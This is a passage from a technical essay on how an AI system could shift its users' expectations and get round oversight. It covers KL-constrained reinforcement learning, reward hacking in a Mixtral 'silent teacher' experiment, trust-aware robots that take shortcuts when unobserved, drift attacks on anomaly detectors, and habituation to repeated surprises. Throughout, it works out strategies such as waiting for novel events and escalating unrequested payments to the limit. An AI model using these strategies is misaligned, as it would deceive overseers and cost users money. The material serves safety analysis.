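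A customer gains when a shop works to look honest. But the mathematics holds whichever type the player imitates, so a household's assistant could build a reputation for boldness in the same way.

### Cohen and colleagues on imitators

The closest formal result comes from Cohen and colleagues, who study a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn a numerical reward. Rewards rarely capture everything the designers care about, so a system that maximizes its reward may behave in a way nobody wanted. Developers of language models therefore keep the trained system close, in KL divergence, to a base model that has only learned to predict what people write. They reason that if people would almost never do something, a system that stays close to a model of people will almost never do it either.

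In the theorem, the base model is an ideal Bayesian predictor that imitates a trusted person. It is conditioned on trusted people's past actions, has many hypotheses about how they behave, and updates on every new action, including those of the system it is supposed to restrain. It treats the system's actions as further evidence of how the trusted person behaves, whereas a user knows that they are watching an assistant and wonders what the assistant is like. Both update, so the theorem is relevant to users to the extent that they, too, revise their credences by Bayes' rule over a wide range of strategies.

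A system can closely match an imitator of a trusted person and still differ greatly from that person. Suppose the person never deletes files without asking, but the imitator was trained on too little data to rule this out and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A system that matches the imitator, deleting files without asking one time in a thousand, has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the person. Training can make the imitator a good predictor of the person, so that the person's divergence from the imitator is small, but safety depends on the system's divergence from the person, which can still be large.

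### Waiting for something new

The household example shows how an optimizer can exploit this gap. Suppose the user assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a strategy that is cautious until the family sells its house and bold from then on. Ten years of cautious conduct would not make this strategy less credible relative to plain caution, because both predict the same conduct until the sale. On the day of the sale, the assistant could switch to boldness with a penalty of about 6.9 nats, the same as if it had switched in the first year.

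A real user may never have thought of such a strategy, but the predictor in the theorem covers every strategy that a computer program could carry out. It uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives each program a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs start with more credence.

Cohen and colleagues next consider an event $E$ that has never happened before, such as a moment when the next action is likely to send an email to the White House. For every program on the predictor's list, they construct a twin that copies the program until $E$ occurs and then pursues the system's reward almost as well as possible. The twin needs $\Delta$ bits of extra code to recognise the event, compute the reward and search for a good policy, so it has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the prior weight of its original.

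Until $E$ happens, a program and its twin make identical predictions, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio between them unchanged. When $E$ finally happens, the twins together still hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the predictor's total credence, and from that moment they all recommend the same reward-seeking policy. By the argument for the entry fee, with $2^{-\Delta}$ in place of $w$, this policy can have a KL divergence from the predictor of at most $\Delta$ bits. Written out,

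$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \;\le\; K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d \quad \text{bits}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the reward-seeking policy, $\xi$ is the predictor, $U$ is the function that scores the system, and $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes its argument. The small constant $d$ accounts for the code that does the searching. The remaining term covers the number that determines when the search stops, which is the target score $v$ multiplied by $\xi(h)$, the probability the predictor gave to the history so far. The target $v$ can be any value below the best attainable score.

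If the extra code were 20 bits, for example, the twins would hold about a millionth of the credence and the switch would take at most 13.9 nats. The system could then run for any length of time without taking more. This holds even if the trusted people would never have done anything of the kind, because the predictor has no data on what they would do after an unprecedented event and so can't rule out something simple.

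The amount of training data does not appear in the bound, so more data does not directly make a looser constraint safe, even though the predictor imitates the trusted people better as it sees more of them. More data has only an indirect effect, because the more has already happened, the more complicated an event must be to be new. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest unprecedented event in someone's past month with the simplest one in their second month of life.

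Their Proposition 2 shows how weak this effect is. Over time, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the simplest sort of event, the arrival of a particular moment. A short program can write out a million, a googol or a far larger number, so however long the system has been running, some easily described moment still lies ahead. Developers of self-driving cars face a practical version of this problem, since new road conditions keep turning up even with enormous datasets.

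A far-sighted system can take advantage of this by waiting. In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues point out that if nothing in its task is urgent, the system can imitate the base model perfectly, using none of its KL allowance, until something new occurs. It can then use the allowance to switch away from imitation, having built a spotless record up to that point.

The result is alarming only if the system is clever enough to find strategies such as seizing control of its own reward, and if no safer strategy can keep reward near its maximum for long. Cohen and colleagues consider these assumptions plausible but don't prove them. They still find KL divergence a better measure to limit than total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any outcome. Under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions whose probability rises are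 those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the base model copies the trusted person perfectly. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out actions to which the base model gives zero probability. They would rather change the base model to a pessimistic imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

### The silent teacher

No current system resembles a Solomonoff predictor, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. Mixtral's base model played a student in a written conversation, and they trained a second system by reinforcement learning to play the teacher. A separate program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. They also used the base model as the standard for the teacher's lines.

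They first tried the usual industry method, a fixed penalty for divergence at each token. Once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty, the teacher learned nothing. They then built a network whose divergence over the whole conversation cannot exceed a budget, which they set at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. A budget of 10 nats is enough to adopt a strategy with a prior weight of one in 22,000, and 20 nats is enough for one in 485 million.

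The teacher learned to send empty lines, because the student's reply then tends to be empty too, and the rating program scores an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. A conversation ended after 256 tokens, so empty lines left room for many replies, each with its own reward. Silence used many nats at first, because the base model usually predicts that teachers will talk. After a few silent exchanges, the base model predicted more silence, and the teacher could continue using almost no additional nats. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for still more replies and again used nats only once. With 10 nats, it couldn't make that switch or guarantee an empty reply every time, but it used nearly all of its budget on the move to silence and partly succeeded.

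This working system follows the same pattern as the household. The base model revises its predictions as the conversation proceeds, and training produced behavior that exploits those revisions. The teacher's own first silences created the new situation, so no unprecedented outside event was necessary.

Cohen and colleagues did not measure how often real teachers behave like this, but they doubt it happens even once in 22,000 conversations, particularly when a student has just said something like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the teacher had moved more than 10 nats from real human conduct while staying within 10 nats of the model of that conduct.

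In conversations twice as long (512 tokens) with the same total budgets, empty lines were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch.

Cohen and colleagues compared the teachers' overall conduct by having another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, judge pairs of transcripts. The table shows the share of comparisons that the first-named teacher won, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

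| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat teacher against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The judge was weak by present standards, but the margins are wide and all in the same direction. Teachers behaved worse, and in simpler ways, the more freedom they had to pursue their reward.

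The evidence has gaps, most of which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. There were only seven training runs, and they discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the teacher hadn't learned to earn much reward. Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian predictor. Silence probably earns the most reward available, but that isn't why it is simple, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's premise that reward-seeking policies have short descriptions. Both the base model and the training were too weak to produce the failure the theorem describes. The experiment does support the middle of the argument, that a predictor tends not to give simple behaviour a very low probability and that an optimizer can exploit this.

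In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter likened the result to adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. In both cases, an optimizer searches within a small permitted distance for changes that the distance measure doesn't capture. The commenter suggested checking that a text looks normal at several scales, both token by token and in summary. A summary of the silent conversation would immediately look odd, but nobody in the discussion had tested the idea.

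### Predictors that are only nearly Bayesian

The ceiling of $\log(1/w)$ assumes a perfect Bayesian, and neither people nor neural networks are that. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out what happens when a predictor merely comes close. Let $\eta$ be the KL divergence from the ideal predictor to the approximate one, over the whole sequence. When the data come from a strategy with prior weight $w$, the ceiling on the approximate predictor's extra surprisal, on average, becomes

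$$\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

This is about 26 bits for a strategy with a credence of 0.01 and an approximation error of a tenth of a bit, compared with 6.6 for a perfect Bayesian. For a credence of one in a million, it is about 158,000 bits, compared with 20.

Li and Teng also prove that the second term can't be removed. Their construction uses an opening to which the ideal predictor assigns a very low probability. After that opening, the approximate predictor wrongly gives even odds on everything for a long stretch. This adds almost nothing to its average error, because the opening hardly ever occurs. But if the real strategy is the unlikely one that produces this opening, the predictor makes the mistake every time. A user who predicts this way could keep being surprised by a bold assistant long after an ideal reasoner would have got used to it.

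That does not clearly favour the step test. A user who stays surprised continues to withhold permission, but this is a worst case, and the extra error is only of the order of $\eta$ when averaged over strategies in proportion to their prior weights. A user whose beliefs have few constraints after a rare event could also become too accepting just as easily as too wary.

An optimizer has reason to seek cases where the error favours it. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies agents that plan with an approximate predictor of their environment. Such an agent's choices determine which situations the predictor is used in, and planning draws the agent towards those where the predictor is too optimistic. A small average error gives little protection there. If the error over a whole episode is at most $\eta$, the error after a history of probability $p$ can be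 as large as $\eta/p$, so a bound of a tenth of a bit allows an error of 100 bits after a one-in-a-thousand history. Suwandi proves that this factor of $1/p$ is unavoidable. A rarely tried action can make the problem worse if it also reveals which rare environment the agent is in.

Any working step test would have the same weakness, because it would rely on an estimate of the user's credences. An assistant that plans using the estimate would tend to end up taking steps that the estimate allows but the user's actual credences would not.

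One response is to make novelty unattractive to the optimizer. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose model of the world allows for a very large loss. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. Whenever its expected value falls below a fixed level, it hands control to a trusted mentor. They prove that the optimizing part of the agent never brings about a simple, checkable event unless a mentor has done so before. An unprecedented event thus leads the optimizer to defer to a mentor, whereas in the theorem of Cohen and colleagues it gives the optimizer its opportunity. The proof assumes an ideal predictor, and Suwandi gives a counterexample in which an approximate version defers at the same moments as the ideal one but lacks its guarantee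 about events.

### Planning with a supervisor's trust

Robotics researchers have built planners that deliberately shape a person's beliefs for later benefit, and for a benign reason. A robot often has a quicker way to do its job than the one its supervisor expects. If it takes the shortcut, the supervisor may think something has gone wrong and stop it, but always doing what the supervisor expects wastes time and effort. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice as a planning problem in which the state is the supervisor's current level of trust.

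In this model, the supervisor watches the robot with a probability that falls as trust rises. Before each task, the robot chooses between the plan the supervisor expects, its own lowest-cost plan and possibly a compromise. Trust goes up a level when the robot follows the expected plan. It also goes up if the robot takes a shortcut while nobody is watching, because the supervisor sees only that the job got done. If the supervisor is watching, a shortcut leaves trust unchanged or lowers it, and a stranger-looking plan is more likely to lower it. The supervisor may also stop the robot, which then incurs a penalty for the unfinished task. The robot chooses the policy with the lowest expected cost over all future tasks, giving less weight to later ones.

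In most settings that Zahedi and colleagues tried with four trust levels, the best policy was to follow the expected plan at the two lower levels and take the shortcut at the two higher ones. In a simulated Mars rover task, where an observer would think the shortcut was impossible, the rover followed the expected plan until trust reached the top level. Its expected long-run cost was 179, compared with 416 for a rover that always followed the expected plan.

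In a test of the policy, 79 participants, nearly all students, each supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. The robot moved around a map to reach a point or fetch coffee, but the participants' map differed from the robot's, so its best route often looked wrong or impossible to them. In each round, a participant could watch the robot, with the option of stopping it, or earn 100 extra points by labelling images. A completed task earned 100 points, a failed one lost 200, and stopping a robot that was doing something wrong earned 50. After every round, the participants filled in a short questionnaire about trust, and their answers determined the robot's next task.

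Twenty-four participants had a robot with the trust-aware policy, 18 had one that always did the expected thing, 17 one that always took the shortcut, and 20 one that chose at random. Zahedi and colleagues left out anyone who had watched three rounds or fewer. In the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for the random one and 0.39 for the one that always took the shortcut. Trust grew somewhat faster with the robot that always did the expected thing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

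The total cost, which combined the robot's route and the time participants spent watching, averaged 156 for the trust-aware robot and 3,170 for the one that always behaved as expected. Much of that gap probably comes from the choice of tasks, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size. On the fourth task, which the robot received at the highest trust level, the expected route had a cost of 500 and the shortcut 19. On the other three, the expected route's cost was between 1.3 and 2.1 times the shortcut's.

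Zahedi and colleagues estimated how often people watch at each level of trust, using the participants who had one of the other three robots. The estimates fell from 72% at the lowest level to 64%, 52% and then 23% at the highest. The trust-aware robot therefore departs from expectation mostly when nobody is looking. Under the step test the user comes to expect the bold strategy, but here the supervisor may never come to expect the shortcuts, because they have largely stopped checking for them.

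In this study the shortcuts were harmless because the robot had the correct map and was doing the job it had been given. Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge the importance of these conditions. If the robot's understanding of the task might be wrong, they suggest adding a heavy penalty for failures that occur while the supervisor isn't watching, so that the robot doesn't build up more trust than it deserves. A robot with a bad goal could use the same planner unchanged, and its record at low trust would look just as good.

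### What short sight removes

A designer could try to remove the incentive by making the assistant short-sighted, scoring each action only by its immediate result. The monitoring rates from the robot study can show what this would change. Suppose the expected plan costs 12, the shortcut costs 6 if nobody is watching, and a robot caught taking it bears a cost of 16 and loses a level of trust. The short-sighted robot considers only the current round, while the far-sighted one also considers all future rounds, giving each 90% of the weight of the one before.

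| Trust level | Chance that someone is watching | Expected cost of the shortcut this round | Short-sighted robot | Far-sighted robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 13.2 | Expected plan | Expected plan |
| 2 | 64% | 12.4 | Expected plan | Expected plan |
| 3 | 52% | 11.2 | Shortcut | Expected plan |
| 4 | 23% | 8.3 | Shortcut | Shortcut |

The two robots act differently only at level three. There the shortcut is already slightly better for the robot than the expected plan, so the short-sighted robot takes it and has about an even chance of being caught. The far-sighted robot follows the expected plan for one more round to reach level four, where people seldom watch. The short-sighted robot does the expected thing at low trust because somebody might stop it now, and takes the shortcut at high trust because probably nobody will. It responds to the current level of trust but never gives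 anything up to raise it.

The household's short-sighted assistant likewise refuses any borderline investment that loses a point. It also has no reason to plan to wait years for an unprecedented event, since waiting helps only if later rewards count.

The designer would also have to keep long-run results out of the rest of the process. Suppose a company trains several versions of an assistant on single decisions, then keeps the version whose users allow it to do the most after six months. None of the versions plans ahead, but the company selects whichever one happens to gain the most permissions, and many rounds of this could produce much the same behaviour as planning.

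Short-sightedness also doesn't stop an assistant from taking stepping stones that are worth taking for their own sake. If each borderline investment in the household example earned a point instead of losing one, the short-sighted assistant would make both, because each would be the better choice at the time. The user's credence that the assistant is bold would rise from 0.01 to 0.45, as before, and the drastic act would pass the step test. The assistant would then take it for its ten points. A far-sighted assistant would do the same things in the same order, so the family couldn't tell from its accounts which kind it had.

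## How fast expectations drift under different kinds of memory

The household's user considered only two strategies, so the drift had an end point. Once they were certain that the assistant was bold, it could do whatever a bold assistant does, but no more. But many expectations concern amounts, such as how large a payment the assistant will make without asking. The user can always get used to a slightly larger payment, so the drift may have no natural end, and its speed matters more.

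Suppose the user expects unrequested payments of about $m$ and tolerates anything up to $m + \delta$. For anything larger, the assistant has to ask first. To find the fastest possible drift, suppose also that it always pays exactly the limit. After payment number $t$, the user moves their expectation part of the way towards what they have just seen:

$$m_{t} = m_{t-1} + g_t\,\delta_t.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the user's tolerance at payment $t$, which is also how far that payment exceeded their expectation, and $g_t$ is the weight they give to it as the latest payment. The total rise in the expectation is the sum of $g_t\,\delta_t$ over all the payments. Different kinds of memory give different weights, which determine how fast the expectation drifts. In the examples below, the user initially expects 100 dollars and tolerates 20 more, so the first limit is 120 dollars.

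### Three users with a fixed tolerance

A user who never updates gives each new payment a weight of zero, so their expectations do not drift and their limit stays at 120 dollars. The assistant can still take the full tolerance every time. Over 1,000 payments, that adds up to 20,000 dollars more than the user expected.

Now take a user who averages all their experience. Their original expectation counts as much as $\kappa$ observed payments, with $\kappa = 10$. The first real payment is then one observation among 11, the next is one among 12, and so on. The first payment of 120 dollars raises the expectation by 20/11, to 101.82 dollars, and the limit to 121.82. A payment of 121.82 dollars then raises the expectation by 20/12, to 103.48. After $T$ payments the total rise is

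$$\delta \sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{1}{\kappa + i} \;\le\; \delta \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{T}{\kappa}\right).$$

This comes to about $2.35\delta$ after 100 payments and $4.57\delta$ after 1,000, so the limit reaches 167 dollars and then 211 dollars. Bayes' rule gives exactly this averaging if the user believes that payments follow a bell curve of known width around a fixed but unknown level, and if the user's initial uncertainty about that level also follows a bell curve.

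Logarithmic growth never stops, but it soon becomes very slow. Once the user has plenty of experience, the assistant has to double the number of payments to drift by another $0.69\delta$. It would need about 231,000 payments to drift by $10\delta$.

If a user gives the latest payment a fixed weight of 0.1, each payment at the limit raises their expectation by $0.1\delta$, or two dollars, no matter how many came before it. Their expectation drifts by $10\delta$ after 100 payments and $100\delta$ after 1,000, when the limit is 2,120 dollars. After 100 payments, their original expectation has a weight of $0.9^{100}$, or about 1/38,000, in their current one, compared with 1/11 for the averaging user.

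A fixed weight is the right long-run rule for a user who believes that the normal level wanders over time, as a family's expenses do when prices rise or children are born. Old payments are then poor evidence of what is normal now. But the user can't tell from the payments alone whether the normal level changed on its own or the assistant changed it.

### A tolerance that widens with experience

So far the tolerance has been a fixed number of dollars, but many people would judge a payment by how much payments usually vary. A surprise of 20 dollars is large if every payment so far has been within a dollar of 100, and small if payments have ranged from 50 to 150. Suppose the user still averages all their experience but now tolerates surprises of up to $k$ times the spread $s$, which is the standard deviation of the payments so far, including the ten imagined ones that represent the original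 expectation.

A payment at the limit now has two effects. It raises the average, and it may also widen the spread, which raises the tolerance for the next payment. If the user has $n$ observations, a payment of $m + ks$ changes the expectation and the squared spread to

$$m' = m + \frac{ks}{n+1}, \qquad s'^2 = s^2 \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}\left(1 + \frac{k^2}{n+1}\right).$$

The factor $n/(n+1)$ dilutes the old variation among one more observation, and the term with $k^2$ adds the variation that the new payment brings. For large $n$, the two together multiply $s^2$ by about $1 + (k^2-1)/n$. Repeated multiplication by factors of this form produces a power law:

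$$s \;\propto\; n^{(k^2-1)/2}.$$

When $k$ is greater than 1, each payment at the limit adds more variation than it dilutes, so the spread grows and the expectation grows in proportion to it. With $k = 2$, the exponent is 1.5. If the tolerance starts at $\delta$, then after 100 payments the expectation has risen by about $16\delta$ and the tolerance has grown to $25\delta$. The limit is the expectation plus the tolerance, so it has risen by $40\delta$. After 1,000 payments, the expectation has risen by about $441\delta$, the tolerance has grown to $658\delta$, and the limit has risen by about $1{,}098\delta$.

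| How the user learns | How the drift grows | After 100 payments | After 1,000 payments | Final limit, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updates | Not at all | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Averages everything, fixed tolerance | Logarithmically | $2.35\delta$ | $4.57\delta$ | 211 |
| Gives the latest payment a weight of 0.1, fixed tolerance | In proportion to $T$ | $10\delta$ | $100\delta$ | 2,120 |
| Averages everything, tolerates twice the spread | Roughly as $T^{1.5}$ | $40\delta$ | $1{,}098\delta$ | About 22,000 |

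At $k = 1$ the spread hardly changes and the drift is logarithmic again. When $k$ is below 1, every permitted payment narrows the spread and the drift has a ceiling. With $k = 0.5$, the limit in this example never passes about 153 dollars, whatever the assistant does. But the user's tolerance also keeps shrinking. After 1,000 payments they would accept only three and a half dollars more than they expected, so the assistant would have to ask about nearly every ordinary variation in a bill.

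The widening tolerance matters because a step test can easily produce it. Suppose the user pictures payments as a bell curve, learning both its centre and its width from experience, and the test uses the probability the user gave to a payment of at least this size. A threshold of about 2.3% then gives $k = 2$, because that is the probability of a payment at least two standard deviations above the average. A threshold of 10%, like the one in the household example, gives a $k$ of about 1.28 and drift that grows roughly as $T^{0.32}$. A threshold of 1% gives growth of about $T^{2.2}$. The dividing line, $k = 1$, corresponds to a threshold of about 16%, which is high for a rule meant to forbid only surprising actions.

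### Why a long memory is not enough

The two averaging users in the table have the same memory. After 1,000 payments, both give the original expectation a weight of about 1% and the newest payment a weight of about one in a thousand, but one has a limit of 211 dollars and the other has a limit of 22,000 dollars. A long memory reduces $g_t$, the weight of each new payment. But the expectation rises by $g_t$ times the tolerance $\delta_t$, so a growing tolerance can more than offset a shrinking weight.

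Remembering individual payments also differs from noticing their pattern. None of the four users notices that every payment has landed exactly on the upper limit, which would be unlikely if payments scattered around a fixed level. Under the step test, a more observant user can be less safe. Suppose a user sees that payments are climbing, expects the latest rise to repeat, and tolerates 20 dollars beyond that. The assistant pays 120 dollars, a rise of 20. The user now expects 140 and permits 160, a rise of 40. The next payment can be 220 dollars, and the hundredth can be 101,100. This user understands the assistant better than the other four do, but because the test measures each payment against what the user expects, anticipating the rises allows larger ones.

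### Detectors that learn from what they accept

This user closely resembles an anomaly detector in computer security, a program that looks for unusual data, such as a web request unlike the ones a server normally receives. Because normal traffic changes, many detectors keep learning from the data they accept. In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), Kloft and Laskov studied how far someone who chooses the data can shift a simple detector of this kind. They extended the analysis in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012).

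The detector represents each item as a point in a space that may have many dimensions. It keeps a centre $c$, the average of its data, and accepts a new point $x$ if the distance $\lVert x - c\rVert$ is at most a fixed radius $r$. It recalculates the centre after each accepted point and discards rejected ones. The centre corresponds to the user's expectation and the radius to their tolerance.

Kloft and Laskov assume that the detector starts from purely innocent data and that an adversary wants it to accept a point that now lies outside the radius. The adversary can add points but cannot alter or delete existing ones, and always knows the detector's rule and current state. Under a standard principle of security, a safeguard shouldn't depend on keeping its workings secret, so they assume the adversary knows the rule. They argue that the adversary can work out the current state by eavesdropping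 on the protected application and collecting roughly the same innocent data that the detector learned from.

Progress is the distance the centre has moved towards the target, measured in radii:

$$D_i = \frac{(c_i - c_0)\cdot a}{r},$$

where $c_i$ is the centre after $i$ added points and $a$ is a vector of length 1 that points from the original centre to the target. For a detector that averages its data, the adversary does best to place every point on the line towards the target, at the very edge of what the detector accepts. So the assumption that the household's assistant always pays the limit matches the best possible attack, even when actions have many features besides their size.

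If the detector averages all the data it has ever accepted, beginning with $n$ innocent points, then

$$D_i \le \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right), \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad i \ge n\left(e^{D_i} - 1\right).$$

This is the same logarithmic drift as the averaging user's, with $n$ in place of $\kappa$. To move the centre by 10 radii, the adversary must add about 22,000 times as many points as the detector started with. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the first analysis of the fixed-radius detector to Nelson in 2005 and to Nelson and Joseph in 2006. Kloft and Laskov credit Nelson and Joseph with the exponential result and give their own proof.

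They call the result optimistic and not very useful in practice, because a detector that keeps all past data can hardly adjust when normal data change. The averaging user has the same difficulty. If the family moved to a city where ordinary bills were twice as high, a user who had already seen 1,000 payments would need to see about 1,000 more before their expectation moved halfway to the new level.

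A detector that can adjust keeps only $n$ points and drops one whenever it accepts another. If it removes a point's worth of the current average each time, the adversary's progress is exactly

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}.$$

With $n = 10$, this corresponds to the user who gives the latest payment a weight of 0.1. Dropping a random point gives the same result on average, and dropping the oldest point also leaves the detector vulnerable to linear drift. A larger $n$ slows the drift, but the drift is still linear.

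Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the stored point nearest to each new one, which should preserve the variety of the detector's memory. In simulations with 100 stored points and 500 added ones, the attacker still made linear progress, which was faster in spaces with more dimensions. With many dimensions, this rule was even less secure than removing the average.

The radius is fixed in all these results. Kloft and Laskov explain that operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and warn that if a detector learned its radius, an attacker could target that too. The user who tolerates twice the spread has a learned radius of this kind, and it turns logarithmic drift into drift that grows as $T^{1.5}$.

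### When ordinary actions pull the expectation back

In the results so far the adversary supplies every new point. Kloft and Laskov next suppose that each new point comes from the adversary with probability $\nu$, and otherwise from a source of innocent data whose average is the original centre. They use the detector with a finite memory and assume for the moment that it accepts all the innocent points. The expected displacement then follows

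$$\mathbb{E}[D_{i+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)\mathbb{E}[D_i] + \frac{\nu}{n}.$$

An adversarial point pushes the centre forward by $1/n$ of a radius, however far it has already gone. An innocent point pulls it back by $1/n$ of its current displacement on average, so the pull strengthens as the centre moves away. The two balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$, which gives a ceiling that holds for any number of points:

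$$\mathbb{E}[D_i] \le \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

If the adversary supplies 5% of the data, the centre moves by at most about 0.05 of a radius on average. At 50% the limit is one radius, at 90% it is nine, and at 100% there is no limit and the centre drifts linearly again. The length of the memory affects how soon the centre approaches the limit, but not the limit itself. Kloft and Laskov simulated a 5% share with a memory of 100,000 points, and the centre closely followed the predicted curve over 500,000 steps. With a short memory, the displacement in a single run can differ more from the average.

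The assumption that the detector accepts every innocent point is artificial, as they acknowledge. Once the centre has moved, some innocent points fall outside the radius and the detector discards them, so the pull back towards the original centre weakens just when it is most useful. They repair the result with a second condition. If the detector would reject more than a share $\alpha$ of innocent points, it returns to its original safe state. Assuming also that innocent data are symmetric about the original centre along the adversary's chosen direction, they prove the ceiling

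$$\mathbb{E}[D_i] \le \frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

For $\nu = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, this is 0.063, compared with 0.053 when the detector accepts every innocent point.

The household example needs no such repair, because the user objects only to payments that are too large. Suppose outside parties such as the landlord and the gas company set half of the payments, which average 100 dollars as before and never exceed 120. The user never objects to these payments, even after the limit has risen, and they keep pulling the expectation down. If the assistant sets all the remaining payments at the limit, the expectation settles at 120 dollars on average and the limit at 140. If outside parties set only one payment in ten, the expectation can reach 280 dollars and the limit 300.

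Whether this protection exists depends on who decides the ordinary payments. An assistant that controls all of them can push them all, which makes $\nu$ equal to 1. Payments that other people set may also depend on the assistant. If it moved the family to more expensive suppliers, the bills would average more than 100 dollars and would help raise the expectation instead of pulling it back.

### Getting used to the same surprise

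An assistant can also repeat the same unexpected action without making it more extreme each time. The robot waiter described by Kulkarni and colleagues does this whenever it goes around two tables that its customers expect it to pass between.

The discount that Kulkarni and colleagues apply to repeated surprise is a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. After each visit, there is a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the customer stops paying attention to the odd route. If the route has a surprise score of $S$ on the first visit, it counts for $\gamma S$ on the next, $\gamma^2 S$ on the one after, and so on. Over $T$ visits the total is

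$$S + \gamma S + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}S = S\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is at most $S/(1-\gamma)$ for any $T$, or $10S$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. The total loss from conforming to expectations has no upper bound as $T$ grows, because the robot incurs it again at every visit.

Suppose a robot can choose between the route its customers expect and a cheaper one that surprises them. The expected route costs one extra unit per visit, and the cheaper one has a surprise cost of three units on the first visit. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the totals are as follows.

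| Visits | Extra cost of the expected route | Surprise cost without discounting | Surprise cost with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 19.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 29.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 30.0 |

Without discounting, the expected route is always the better choice. With discounting, a planner that compares totals chooses the surprising route whenever it expects 29 visits or more. A larger first surprise only raises the number of visits needed. If the first surprise were 300 units instead of three, the surprising route would still have the lower total over about 3,000 visits, because that total could never exceed 3,000 units.

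Kulkarni and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in simulations where a planner decided whether to alter a robot's surroundings or its rules to make its behaviour less surprising. In one delivery problem, observers believed that workers could load a truck wherever the driver was. The planner could require the driver to get out first, which made the behaviour match the observers' revised expectations but added a step to every delivery. This change was worthwhile for a single delivery, but over 50 deliveries it was not worthwhile at any of the four weights they tried for surprise. Without the discount, a longer horizon could only have strengthened the case for a change already worth making.

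The discount has the same form as one of the kinds of memory in the table of users. If someone gives the latest action a fixed weight of 0.1 and repeatedly sees the same unexpected action, the gap between the action and their expectation shrinks by 10% each time. If surprise is proportional to the gap, it fades exactly as it does with $\gamma = 0.9$. For the user who averages all experience, with an original expectation worth ten observations, the gap shrinks more slowly, to $10/(10+t)$ of its original size after $t$ repetitions. Total surprise then grows without limit, but only logarithmically. In the two-route example, the surprising route becomes the better choice if there are at least 60 visits, instead of 29. Each repetition is as surprising as the first only for the user who never updates.

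In this model, a repeated behaviour becomes less surprising but not necessarily less harmful. A detour around two tables does a customer no more harm on the fiftieth visit than on the first, so there is little reason to keep objecting to it. An unrequested payment of 120 dollars also costs the family the same amount each time, but fifty of them cost 6,000 dollars. If the assistant's planner counted surprise as the only harm to the user, it would assign almost no penalty to the fiftieth payment.

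The speed of the change depends heavily on $\gamma$. Kulkarni and colleagues chose 0.9 for their simulations rather than estimating it from people's reactions. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* later restates the model unchanged. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the surprising route in the example would need 283 visits to become the better choice.

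## How people's expectations of AI change with experience

The drift models make assumptions, such as how much weight the user gives to the latest action and how quickly a repeated surprise fades. Studies of real people can help check these assumptions, although they measure different things. Some researchers ask people what they expect from an AI. Others record what people approve, how much they delegate, or how they react when a robot makes mistakes.

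### What people report after each result

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Each person did ten trials of each task, for 7,200 trials in all. In each trial, they saw the AI's answer, chose whether to rely on it and learned whether it was right. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future.

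Biswas and colleagues compared these ratings with what an ideal Bayesian would have reported. If a participant begins with a belief of $p_0$, and the AI then gets $c$ answers right and $f$ wrong, the benchmark is

$$p(c,f) = \frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f},$$

where $S$ is the number of observations that the opening belief is worth. This is the averaging user of the drift models, with $S$ in place of $\kappa$. For example, if a participant starts at 70% and $S$ is 10, one wrong answer lowers the benchmark to 64%. To estimate $S$, the experimenters asked participants before each task what they would believe after a single right or wrong answer. Where the replies gave no usable estimate, Biswas and colleagues mostly set $S$ to 10.

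In 67.3% of trials the rating did not change, and in another 9.1% it changed by less than five points. Overall, ratings moved about half as far as the benchmark, with a slope of 0.494 (1 would match the benchmark). Among the ratings that changed, the slope was 0.949.

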